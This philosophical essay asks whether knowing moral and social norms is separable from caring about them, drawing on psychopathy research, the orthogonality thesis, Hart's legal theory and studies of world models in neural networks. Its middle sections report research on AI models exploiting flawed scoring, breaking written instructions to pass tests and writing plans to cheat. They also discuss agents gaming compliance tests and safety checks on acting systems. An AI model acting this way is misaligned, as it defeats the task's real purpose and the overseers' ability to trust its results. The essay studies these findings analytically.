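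Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They excluded the moral/conventional test and looked at dilemmas and questionnaires about moral reasoning. Psychopathic traits had a correlation of 0.14 with atypical answers (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), accounting for about 2% of the variation. The correlation averaged 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that the true figure may be lower than 0.14. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

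Even 0.14 may exaggerate the deficit, because Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to kill one person to save five as atypical, and many moral philosophers would defend that choice. However, fewer than one participant in ten came from a sample listed as forensic, so the average mostly describes students and members of the public. They conclude that psychopathic people may have an intact understanding of morality but little concern for it. In a separate analysis, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm when judging whether something was wrong (correlation −0.26), as one would expect of people who know that harm matters to others but care less about it themselves.

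Some evidence points against this view. The 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which researchers asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only personal standards, they should make no difference to answers about society. The results suggested that the traits were linked to both personal standards and knowledge of social ones.

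The other is more specific. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) found that psychopathic traits were more closely related to judgments about frightening people than to judgments about hurting them. People with more of these traits were worse at recognising that a threatening statement would make them afraid, and this statistically accounted for their greater tolerance of such statements. The study had only 40 participants, too few to put much confidence in that analysis. Still, Haugeland's argument depends on this kind of error, and the result suggests that someone who seldom feels fear may not see what is wrong with causing it.

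Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain, are counterexamples to views like Michael Smith's. They reason about moral questions much as other people do, but they behave badly and lack the usual bodily response to emotionally charged pictures. Critics answer that the patients may only be reporting what others call right or wrong, or may be motivated after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people injured early in life can become violent, while those injured as adults do not. The adults learned their moral concepts while they still responded normally, so they may show only that someone can still understand morality after they stop caring about it, not that someone could come to understand it without ever having cared.

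Psychopathic people also have plenty at stake for themselves, since they want money, status and release from prison, and they grew up among people who cared about right and wrong. The studies give fairly good evidence that someone can know most moral norms while caring little about the people those norms protect, but they don't show what a being that cared about nothing could learn.

### The orthogonality thesis

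Nick Bostrom made a Humean claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could thus be far better than people at all three and have making paperclips as its only final goal.

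Bostrom does not think the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume's theory of motivation, because even if some beliefs could motivate on their own, a strong enough desire might outweigh them. It also matters little if someone insists, as Lemelin does, that real understanding includes caring. Bostrom's argument requires only that the machine be competent, so he could drop the word "understanding" without changing it. But the thesis is about what is possible, not how often a given way of building machines will produce intelligence with strange goals. A training process might well link a machine's intelligence to its goals.

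A common objection to warnings about AI was that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what its makers meant. Rob Bensinger, who worked for years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for such warnings, answered it in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would know what people meant, but argued that it would act on that knowledge only if it already had the goal of doing so. Programmers have to set a machine's goals while it is still weak enough to control, and he expected it to understand human values well only later, when it might be too late to use that understanding.

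### The dispute over language models' grasp of values

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at the forecasting organisation Epoch, argued that GPT-4 counted against earlier warnings from MIRI. He said MIRI's researchers had expected it to be very hard to obtain any usable procedure for telling good outcomes from bad ones. GPT-4 seemed to be such a procedure, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get roughly the verdict an ordinary person would give. Barnett said he was not accusing the researchers of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

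One text in dispute was a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In it, a man has a device that can bring about any outcome he specifies, and he wants his mother out of a burning building. He asks for her to be far from the building's centre, and the device blows the building up, throwing her away from it. Yudkowsky concluded that no safe wish is simpler than the whole of human morality. Barnett read this as a claim about how hard it is to specify what people want, and argued that GPT-4 could easily have pointed out that the man did not want his mother dead. Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that MIRI had always been talking about how to get values into a machine's preferences, which they said was a different problem from getting them into its predictions.

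Bensinger's 2013 essay supports them on that point, since it says outright that the machine would know what humans value. But it also supports Barnett more than they allowed. Bensinger expected a good grasp of human values to arrive too late to help, but in 2023 people could still retrain or switch off a system that had one. That makes one part of the problem look easier than it did, although a procedure that people can consult does not give a machine any motive to follow it.

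How much easier this is depends on how well the model understands human values. In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot failed to recognise some situations in which human values were at risk. They distinguish weak alignment, which produces acceptable answers in common situations, from strong alignment, which also requires reasoning about what people intend and what their actions will cause. The chatbots they tested are now two years old, so newer versions may not fail in the same ways.

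The distinction still matters, because agreeing with people about ordinary cases only shows accuracy on similar cases. Suppose a judge of plans wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. It will score very well on a test of a few hundred cases. But a planner that searches through 100,000 harmful plans will find about 100 that the judge approves, and if the planner prefers harmful plans for some other reason, it will choose one of them.

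### Models that state a norm and break it

There is now evidence that a model can know a norm and still break it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that several recent language models had exploited flaws in the scoring of its tests. OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of AI research tasks, and in fewer than 1% of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether its actions matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

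Earlier programs had also exploited their scoring. A 2016 program for a boat-racing game got high scores without finishing the race, but nothing in it could have represented what its designers wanted, so a lack of knowledge was enough to explain its behavior in a way that it isn't for o3. A Humean can easily explain o3's behavior. Predicting a huge amount of human writing taught the model what users want, and later training that rewarded high scores shaped what it does.

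But a model that can state a norm when asked may not use it while working on a task. A driver who knows the speed limit may not be thinking about it as he overtakes. METR's question focused o3's input on the user's intentions, whereas the input during the task was mostly code and scores. If nothing inside the model represented the user's wishes during the task, o3 was closer to inattentive than indifferent.

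There is evidence both that models break norms out of indifference and that they do so through inattention. In ImpossibleBench (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. On other tasks, stricter wording greatly reduced the cheating, as one would expect if the models had learned the norm but were not attending to it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, also in 2025, read the reasoning a model wrote before acting and found explicit plans to cheat in some of it. Inattention is a poor explanation for those cases if the written reasoning reflects what produced the action.

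Researchers could learn more by looking inside a model while it works for a signal that represents the user's likely objection, then strengthening or suppressing that signal. If the signal was present while the model cheated, and changing it did not affect the cheating, the model would resemble Brink's amoralist. If the signal was absent until somebody asked, METR's ten answers would show only what the model can say about its behaviour afterwards.

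### Bengio's Scientist AI

If knowledge and goals are separable, it may be possible to build a machine that has knowledge but no goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a machine, called "Scientist AI", in February 2025. It would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data and give each one a probability, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Neither would choose actions to achieve an outcome. The system would also treat what people write as evidence, so it would distinguish "someone claimed that this drug is safe" from "this drug is safe".

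Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the system as a check on machines that do act. Before an action goes ahead, it would estimate the probability of serious harm under every theory it considers plausible. Suppose it gives one theory a probability of 70% and a second 29%, and that these put the risk of harm at zero and one in 1,000. A third theory has a probability of only 1% but puts the risk at one half. The overall risk is

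0.70 × 0 + 0.29 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00529,

or about one in 190. With a limit of one in 1,000, the system would block the action, almost entirely because of a theory that it thinks is probably false. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would let the action through.

The main objection is that a predictor without goals is very easy to turn into a system that has them. Someone can ask it which action would be most likely to make a company rich, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The predictor still has no goals, but the whole arrangement pursues one as steadily as any agent. Bengio can say that a company that does this has chosen to build an agent, and that the safeguard should check that agent. This answer is reasonable for careful users but does not address the risk from careless ones.

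The writer Gwern Branwen made a deeper version of the objection in 2016, before the proposal. He argued that systems which choose their own actions will also become better at predicting, because they can decide which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing. A system that had to wait for others to make those decisions would fall behind. Bengio and his colleagues suggest that their system could work out which experiment would best distinguish between its theories and leave people to decide whether to run it. That works fairly well for laboratory experiments, but it is less clear that it works for the thousands of small decisions about what to calculate next, which no person could approve one at a time.

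## Describing a practice from outside and taking part in it

Bengio's proposed system would treat everything people say and do as evidence. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asked what someone misses by studying a society's rules this way. He imagined an observer on a busy street who learns only that cars will probably stop when the traffic light turns red. This observer treats the light as a sign of what will happen next, the way other people treat dark clouds as a sign of rain.

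An outside observer's forecasts may be excellent. If 990 of every 1,000 cars that reach a red light stop, he will put the chance that the next one stops at 99%. But the drivers treat the light as a signal to stop, which gives each of them a reason to stop and a reason to blame anyone who drives on. Finnis (2007), in *On Hart's Ways*, notes that Hart italicised "reason" more often than any other noun in the book.

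Suppose that 99% of cars also stop at a tree that has fallen across another road. Driving around the tree isn't wrong, but running a red light is, unless the driver has an excuse such as a passenger who is bleeding to death. The observer's figures for the tree and the light are the same, and they don't record whether a driver did wrong or had an excuse.

### Adding the blame to the forecast

The observer could also record the blame, noting for example that six of every ten drivers who go through a red light get hooted at or fined, and that nobody hoots at drivers who drive round the tree. The observer can then tell the two cases apart. Hart granted that someone with this kind of knowledge could live among a group without getting into trouble.

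Hart argues in the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* that having a duty is different from being likely to suffer for disobedience. John Austin, a nineteenth-century legal philosopher, had thought they were the same. A man called up by the army may have fled the country or bribed the police, so that nobody will punish him. He still has a duty to report, and there is no contradiction in saying so. Conversely, someone who hands his money to a gunman would suffer if he refused, but he has no duty to comply. A driver who goes through a red light on an empty road at three in the morning has almost no chance of being blamed, but the duty to stop is the same as at noon.

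Hart's main objection is that breaking a rule gives people a reason to punish the offender as well as grounds for predicting the punishment. If "he broke the law" only meant "I will probably punish him", a judge could not offer it as her reason for punishing him.

An even more detailed forecast could capture most of this. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, explains that Hart's "internal point of view" is the attitude of accepting a rule. Someone who accepts a rule intends to follow it, criticises people who break it, does not object when others criticise them, and uses words such as "ought" and "wrong". An observer can record and predict all of these. He can learn, for instance, that drivers think it fair to hoot at someone who jumps a red light but unfair to hoot at a learner who has stalled, and that they would fault the driver on the empty road if they knew about him. Shapiro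 calls this approach "hermeneutic" because it includes how participants see the practice, and he points out that Hart wrote about law this way.

So the forecast can include the fact that drivers treat a red light as a reason to stop, without the forecaster treating it as a reason himself. Someone who says "he ought to have stopped" applies the group's rule to a driver, while someone who says "they think he ought to have stopped" describes the group. In another chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart compares the phrase "It is the law that ..." with a cry of "Out" or "Goal". People who use these words are judging what happened by rules they share, whereas an observer records that a group has such rules. An observer with a complete forecast of the richer kind doesn't accept the rules, but it is hard to name a fact about the practice that he doesn't know.

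Hart allowed that people accept rules out of self-interest, habit, or a wish to do as others do, and Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law just for her salary. Such a judge takes part in the practice without caring about it in Haugeland's sense. According to *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?*, Hart's analysis leaves room for a theory that explains social rules through the choices people make in pursuing their own aims. If that theory succeeded, an observer would know why people accept their rules but could still decline to accept them himself.

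An observer who entirely ignores people's acceptance of rules will sooner or later forecast badly. Green remarks in *Hart's positivism*, a set of course notes, that an outsider's observations won't be accurate without an understanding of the internal side of rules. On 3 September 1967, for example, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. An observer relying only on decades of traffic counts would have confidently predicted that people would drive on the left that morning, but anyone who knew that Swedes were following a rule, and that their government had changed it, would have predicted correctly. This is a reason to expect an accurate predictor of social life to represent people's rules, though it gives the predictor no reason to obey them.

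### Identifying what people are doing

Hart's observer knows that he is watching cars stop, but Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that an outsider who lacks the participants' concepts often can't say what people are doing. A man who marks a slip of paper and drops it into a box may be voting, entering a raffle or rehearsing a play, and his movements would look the same in each case. Raising a hand can also be a vote, though it looks quite different. Winch held that whether two actions are of the same kind depends on the rules of the practice they belong to, so an observer who doesn't know those rules can't classify what he sees.

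Charles Taylor added in 1971, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, that such concepts help to make the practices what they are. People can only negotiate if they see themselves as separate parties with their own interests. In the traditional Japanese village Taylor describes, people sought unanimous decisions and had no place for such bargaining, so an observer who recorded "negotiations" there would be wrong. Taylor also concluded that when people develop new concepts and live by them, nobody can forecast the result because the words for it do not exist yet, just as a forecaster in 1400 could not have predicted the turnout at a general election.

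These arguments show that a forecaster needs the participants' concepts to ask certain questions. A machine that tracked every body in a polling station might predict every movement without the concept of voting. But to predict turnout with it, someone would have to specify which movements counted as voting, which requires that concept. A model trained on newspapers acquires the concept, or at least the word and its uses, from its data. Since Winch requires only that an observer grasp the participants' concepts, an anarchist who thinks elections are a fraud can identify a vote as well as anyone.

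Winch also thought that an observer could predict very accurately without understanding. More than twenty years before Searle's Chinese room, he wrote that someone might know the statistical probability of every word in Chinese and not understand Chinese, or even realise that it was a language. Winch treats this as obvious, and it is if the probabilities are simply counts of how often each word occurs. Sutskever had in mind predictions that have to be right for every possible context, including the last page of a detective novel, and for those Winch's claim is less obvious.

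The sociologist Max Weber rejected the much stronger demand that an observer must have been in the participants' position, writing that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar. In 49 BC Caesar led an army across the Rubicon, a small river in northern Italy. To see this as the start of a civil war rather than just soldiers wading through water, a historian has to know that a Roman governor could not lawfully bring his troops into Italy, but she need not have commanded an army or wanted power. Weber thought that sharing an experience in imagination made an interpretation more vivid but was not essential to it, and Winch could agree with all of this.

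Weber and Winch did disagree about how to check an interpretation. Weber thought that even an exact regularity was unintelligible until someone found a meaning in it, and that a plausible meaning remained a guess until the observed course of events supported it. Winch replied that someone who mistook a tribe's magical rites for a crude kind of science would never discover the mistake from statistics. That seems too strong. If a rain dance were a crude technique for making rain, the dancers should lose interest in it or change the steps after enough dry years. If they went on as before, this would count against the scientific reading. Testing a prediction of what they will do when the dance fails might therefore reveal the mistake, even though a record of when they usually dance would not.

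### Speaking from a point of view one does not share

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who studied under Hart, used the term "detached statement" for a statement made from the point of view of a law that the speaker doesn't accept. In his example, a Catholic who is an expert in rabbinical law advises an observant Jewish friend who knows less about it. The Catholic says, "You should not eat that." He isn't speaking as a participant, because he doesn't accept the law. He also isn't reporting what Jews believe, as an observer would, because the question may be so obscure that nobody has ever considered it.

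Detached statements differ from forecasts because a vote cannot settle whether they are true. Suppose rabbis must decide whether meat grown from animal cells in a laboratory counts as meat under the dietary laws. A forecaster who has studied earlier rulings might say that 70% of them will decide it does. The Catholic argues from the texts that it does. If most rabbis then decide it doesn't, the forecaster will have to lower his figure for similar questions, but the Catholic can maintain that the rabbis have made a mistake, and might even persuade them. Michael Smith's amoralist, who uses "wrong" only for what other people call wrong, could not correct those people in this way.

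The Catholic understands rabbinical law very well by Woodward's test, because he can work out how the verdict would change if the dish or the occasion were different. Finnis agrees that historians, advocates and detectives can understand other people's reasons thoroughly without endorsing them, and says it would be "sheer folly" to mix in one's own values. But he makes an exception for anyone who wants to say what law in general is. Such a theorist has to decide which features matter among the different things people have called law, and Finnis thinks this depends on judgments about what law is good for. If he is right, nobody can construct a neutral theory of law in general, even though someone who is neutral about the dietary laws can know them completely.

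The Catholic has never kept the law himself. Whether that would show in his answers is an empirical question, which researchers have studied by having outsiders try to pass as experts. He also lacks the authority to shape the law. When a respected rabbi rules on a question that the texts don't settle, the ruling can become part of the law, while the same argument from the Catholic remains an outsider's opinion. But he can understand the law without having that authority, just as a judge who retires can no longer decide cases but still knows as much law as before.

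### People one answers and people one manages

Hart made a similar point about people in a 1961 lecture that Finnis quotes. He said that persons do not see one another "merely as so many bodies moving" in ways that are sometimes harmful. They see intentions and choices, and often care about these more than about the movements. P. F. Strawson made this contrast famous a year later in *Freedom and Resentment*. If someone treads on a man's hand, it hurts just as much whether it was an accident or a sign of contempt, but he will resent only the contempt. Strawson thought that people who feel resentment, gratitude or forgiveness treat the other person as someone who can answer for what he does. People who take what he called the objective attitude instead treat the other person as someone to manage, cure or train, as a nurse might treat a delirious patient. Strawson wrote that one can fight such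 a person or even negotiate with him, but can't really reason with him.

Suppose a woman complains that her husband never cooks. He might work out that she complains mostly on Thursdays, after her late shift, and have flowers ready. Or he might consider whether she is right. Even if he predicted her complaints very accurately, she would have good reason to feel insulted if predicting them was all he did.

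Strawson's contrast between resenting or forgiving people and taking the objective attitude toward them is mainly about how people should treat each other. He didn't claim that people who resent or forgive one another predict one another better. He allowed that anyone can take the objective attitude for a while, to make policy, to escape the strain of involvement or out of curiosity, and he doubted only that people could live that way all the time. The contrast also bears on knowledge in one respect. A husband who only manages his wife will learn that she thinks the arrangement is unfair, but he may never find out that it is unfair, because to do so he has to weigh what she says as a claim that could be true. A friend with no part in the marriage could also weigh her claim that way.

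### Deciding and predicting

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the word on his list. If the detective has written "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the record, and he should change the word. Philosophers often cite this example as the source of the Humean argument about how beliefs and desires fit the world.

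A forecast resembles the detective's record. If the detective predicted butter because the man had bought it on ten earlier trips, and the man buys margarine instead, the detective has a reason to revise his prediction, while the man has a reason to go back to the shop. When the man himself says "I'm going to buy butter," he is usually stating an intention, but he might be making a resigned guess about his own habits.

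In a 1958 article that Finnis discusses, Stuart Hampshire and Hart argued that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. They added that someone who has decided to do something is certain he will do it, and that this certainty comes from his reasons for acting, not from evidence about his past behaviour. Finnis accepts that people know their own actions without observation, but he thinks Hampshire and Hart confused this knowledge with certainty about the future. His criticism seems right, since a man can fully intend to buy butter and still doubt that the shop has any left.

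In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Suppose the gambler stands outside the casino and tries to predict from his record whether he will gamble tonight. He has gone in on eight of the last ten such evenings, so he puts the chance at 80%. Moran thinks the gambler is treating his resolution as a fact about a stranger, when he has to settle the question by making up his mind. The 80% figure gives him no reason to go in, and if he takes it as the answer, he has stopped deciding whether to gamble.

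In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić asks what people should believe about their own difficult projects. If one in ten attempts to quit smoking lasts a year, and a woman with ordinary willpower decides to quit, her friends should expect her to fail. Marušić argues that she can reasonably believe she will succeed, because quitting is up to her and she has good reasons to do it. In his view, someone who tells herself her chances are 10% is looking at her own action as if it were another person's.

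Nine in ten women who reasoned this way would be wrong. A smoker could also decide to quit without believing that she will manage it and, because she knows the odds, buy nicotine patches and ask her partner to hide the cigarettes. Marušić can say that evidence of difficulty should shape her plans without settling what she will do. But if she is smoking again by March, she never knew that she would succeed. Deciding can give knowledge of the future only to people who reliably do what they decide, and we can learn by observation whether someone is such a person.

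People also tend to overrate themselves. In 2000 the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported that 83% of a group of students said they would buy a daffodil for charity, but only 43% did. The students predicted their peers' behavior much more accurately, guessing that 56% would buy one. Deciding what to do is therefore often a poor way to predict what one will do, but even the best forecast cannot replace a decision.

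### Norms and language models

*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) applies this distinction between describing and taking part to language models. One of its examples is a program that writes captions for photographs and has learned that certain patterns of pixels go with the words "there is a tiger". To the extent that its captions are accurate, the program conforms to a norm of English. A person who says the same words ought to have grounds for them, and commits herself to further claims, such as that there is an animal with four legs. Other people can object that the animal is only a large tabby cat, or reject the norm itself and ask who made it the rule. Schlangen uses the term "norm participation" for treating norms as reasons that speakers can offer, ask for and dispute.

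These disputes are common. Schlangen cites a study of several languages that found speakers trying to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Some of these disputes go to court. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, following ordinary usage rather than botany, which classes them as fruit.

Schlangen considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate program would never need correcting, so nobody could tell whether it was taking part in the practice or only conforming to it. He replies that this assumes a single correct set of norms that is already in the data. There is no such set for a word like "weed", and a program's accuracy only measures its agreement with whoever labelled the examples. This reply works well for caption programs, but less well for a model that has also learned from gardeners' arguments and can predict who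 will call a dandelion a weed, and on what grounds.

Schlangen wrote that a system would come closer to using language meaningfully if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and responded to correction. Today's chatbots do much of this within a conversation, although correcting one usually leaves the underlying model unchanged. They still can't suffer the consequences of a false claim, so Schlangen thinks the organisations that deploy them have to take responsibility for what the chatbots produce.

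The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment in a shared "game of giving and asking for reasons", and people have used his work to support opposite conclusions. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think his account suits language models because it explains meaning by norms and inferences, whether or not the speaker has intentions. They find a source of norms in the way developers train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on that model. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted probability that a person will prefer it is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Like Hart's observer when he adds blame to his forecast, the second model predicts approval without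 being required to approve of anything.

Fenoglio holds in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that such training leaves all the norms with the people, who judge the model's output, decide whether it counts as a reason and bear the responsibility for using it. He describes taking part in a practice as a standing, not an ability, and participants as those who can challenge and sanction one another. On this view, no behaviour could show that a model has this standing, a consequence Fenoglio says he intends. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines this standing.

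This is plausible as an account of responsibility. But Fenoglio also treats understanding as a status that people have within a practice, and the example of the retired judge suggests that someone can lose a standing and keep the understanding that went with it. He could answer that she still belongs to the wider community of people who give and ask for reasons. His argument that understanding depends on belonging comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. According to this argument, any finite series of answers fits many different rules, so nothing about an isolated system determines which rule it is following. Only correction by others can determine that. But people constantly correct language models, so the models are not isolated. This correction runs almost entirely one way, but so does much of the correction that small children receive. In a study that Schlangen cites, about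 half of infants' early attempts to communicate led to some kind of repair. Participation may therefore begin with one-way correction, at least in children.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives a practical reason to care about the difference. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that anyone who wants to know the law should look at it as a bad man would, caring only about what will happen to him. Kolt doubts that threats would control AI agents much more capable than people, because their motives may be unlike ours and it may be impossible to switch them off. An agent that took Hart's internal point of view would obey the law even when nobody was watching. It might also respect a law's purpose, whereas an agent told to make as much money as it legally could would search for loopholes. Kolt thinks it would be very hard to build agents that see themselves as bound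 by duty, and that agents might learn to game any test of whether they do.

On Shapiro's reading, Hart requires less than this. Accepting a rule means having a lasting disposition to follow it and to hold oneself and others to it, for whatever reason. Testers could check whether an agent follows a rule when it sees no sign of monitoring, reports its own breaches, and objects when another agent breaks the rule. OpenAI's o3, which cheated but later said that doing so went against the user's wishes, would fail the first part. An agent that passed every part, and not only because it recognised the test, would have accepted the rule in Hart's sense, whether or not it thought it had a duty to follow it.

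## Do accurate networks learn the structure behind their data?

The arguments so far do not settle whether a network that predicts well has learned how its domain works or has only found shortcuts that work on its data. Researchers can check this most easily in domains whose structure they already know. They have trained networks on records of board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits, then tested whether the networks had learned the board, the street map or the law of gravity.

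### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which a list of moves does not include.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 squares, and the network had to predict the next square. The researchers gave it no rules and no information about a board. On new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't fully explain this accuracy, because the error rate rose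 only to 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

As a network processes a game, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Li and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while probes of the same kind misclassified roughly 26% on an untrained network. Training had therefore put an almost complete record of the board into the activations.

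A probe can also find information that the network never uses. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a single-layer Othello network that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. They could read the board from its activations, but the network did not use that information to predict moves, so its record of the board was not a world model.

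Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its record of the board by changing the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour. If the network does use that record, its predictions should then suit the altered position. For a position with, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the legal moves missing and the illegal ones present. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edits worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have seen such positions in training, so it must have a general way of working out legal moves from a board.

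Li and colleagues had first tried a linear probe, which only adds up the activations with fixed weights, and it was wrong about more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that it failed because the network records discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right about 99.6% of squares. The researchers could also turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own just by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations, after which the network made 0.10 errors per position instead of 2.72. When a probe finds nothing, therefore, the researchers may only have described the structure in the wrong terms.

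Nanda and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a rough rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions correctly in these late positions. The network seems to combine a model of the board with simpler rules that work most of the time, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two it has.

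### Taxi routes

Checking whether a network's moves are legal is a weak test of whether it has learned the structure of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

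For a harder test, they used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a taxi's starting point, its destination and the direction of each step, such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks. The first network produced the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of starting point and destination.

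The researchers then forced detours on the taxi by sometimes replacing the network's chosen direction with another legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to between 66% and 69%, depending on how they chose the detours. With a 10% chance it fell to between 6% and 8%, and with a 50% chance to zero. Routes in this network's training data average about 40 turns, and at a 1% chance per turn, the probability of making 40 turns without a detour is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. So the network seems to have failed on nearly every route with even one detour.

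The network trained on wanderings did much better. When the researchers replaced half of its turns at random, 97% of its routes were still valid. But when Vafa and colleagues collected its routes between 6,400 pairs of places and tried to draw a map on which all of them would be possible, using the real streets wherever they could, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone didn't explain the result. They concluded that even this network was very far from having recovered the street map.

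Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same network and came to a different conclusion. They averaged the activations from rides through each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for it. For 99.6% of intersections, matching the current activations to the nearest pattern identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. They then replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual position with the pattern for another intersection, from which a different move led to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network made the move that was right for the new position. It never made that move without the edit, and it made it in 8% of cases when they used the patterns of random intersections.

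The network also has a signal for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but seldom reached distant destinations.

They trace the impossible streets to the network sometimes losing track of the taxi's position, even though its map is good. Each layer has only 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network then makes a move that would be legal there. This happens mainly when a taxi has already gone a long way and still has far to go, which almost never occurred in training.

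If this explanation is right, strengthening the signal for the correct position should help. When Beckmann and colleagues did this repeatedly, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of position therefore explains many of the network's failures, but the network still failed 28% of the severe tests, so either the explanation or the repair is incomplete.

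The shortest-route network did much worse on the same measurements. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and editing the taxi's position usually worked for only 14.9% of them, compared with 94% in the network trained on wanderings. A trained probe in the earlier study had located the taxi correctly about 91% of the time, so the activations contain information about position, but the network seems to make little use of it. The network has a compass but apparently a very poor map, and it still finds the shortest route across Manhattan 97% of the time.

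The difference probably comes from the training data. A third network, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, was as large as the one trained on wanderings, yet Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 17.1% of its intersections. It was trained on a third as many routes, so the amount of data may also have mattered. But a random wanderer reaches the same corner from many directions and with many destinations, so a network that predicts the wanderer's moves benefits more from keeping track of the corner itself. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games still played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. This fits the theorems of Richens and colleagues, which derive a world model from competence across many goals or changes rather than from accuracy on one kind of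 case.

### Orbits and the inductive bias probe

Even a network with a good map of its domain may use it only for the task it learned first. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised a test of whether a network applies what it has learned to new tasks. They call it an inductive bias probe, but unlike the Othello probes, it does not read activations.

A few examples always fit many rules. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to adopt one kind of rule over others. Suppose someone who knows Othello is told that some games, each stopped after ten moves, are "red" and others are "blue", and that the label depends only on the position reached. Two games can reach the same position by different orders of moves, and she will give both the same label even if she has been told the label of only one. Someone who sees each game only as a list of squares may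 well label them differently.

To run the test, researchers choose a structure the network may have learned, such as the Othello board. They make up many small sets of examples in which the answers depend only on that structure, train a separate copy of the network on each set, and test the copies on new cases. If the network has adopted the structure, the copies should treat two cases alike when they share an underlying state, and often treat them differently when they don't.

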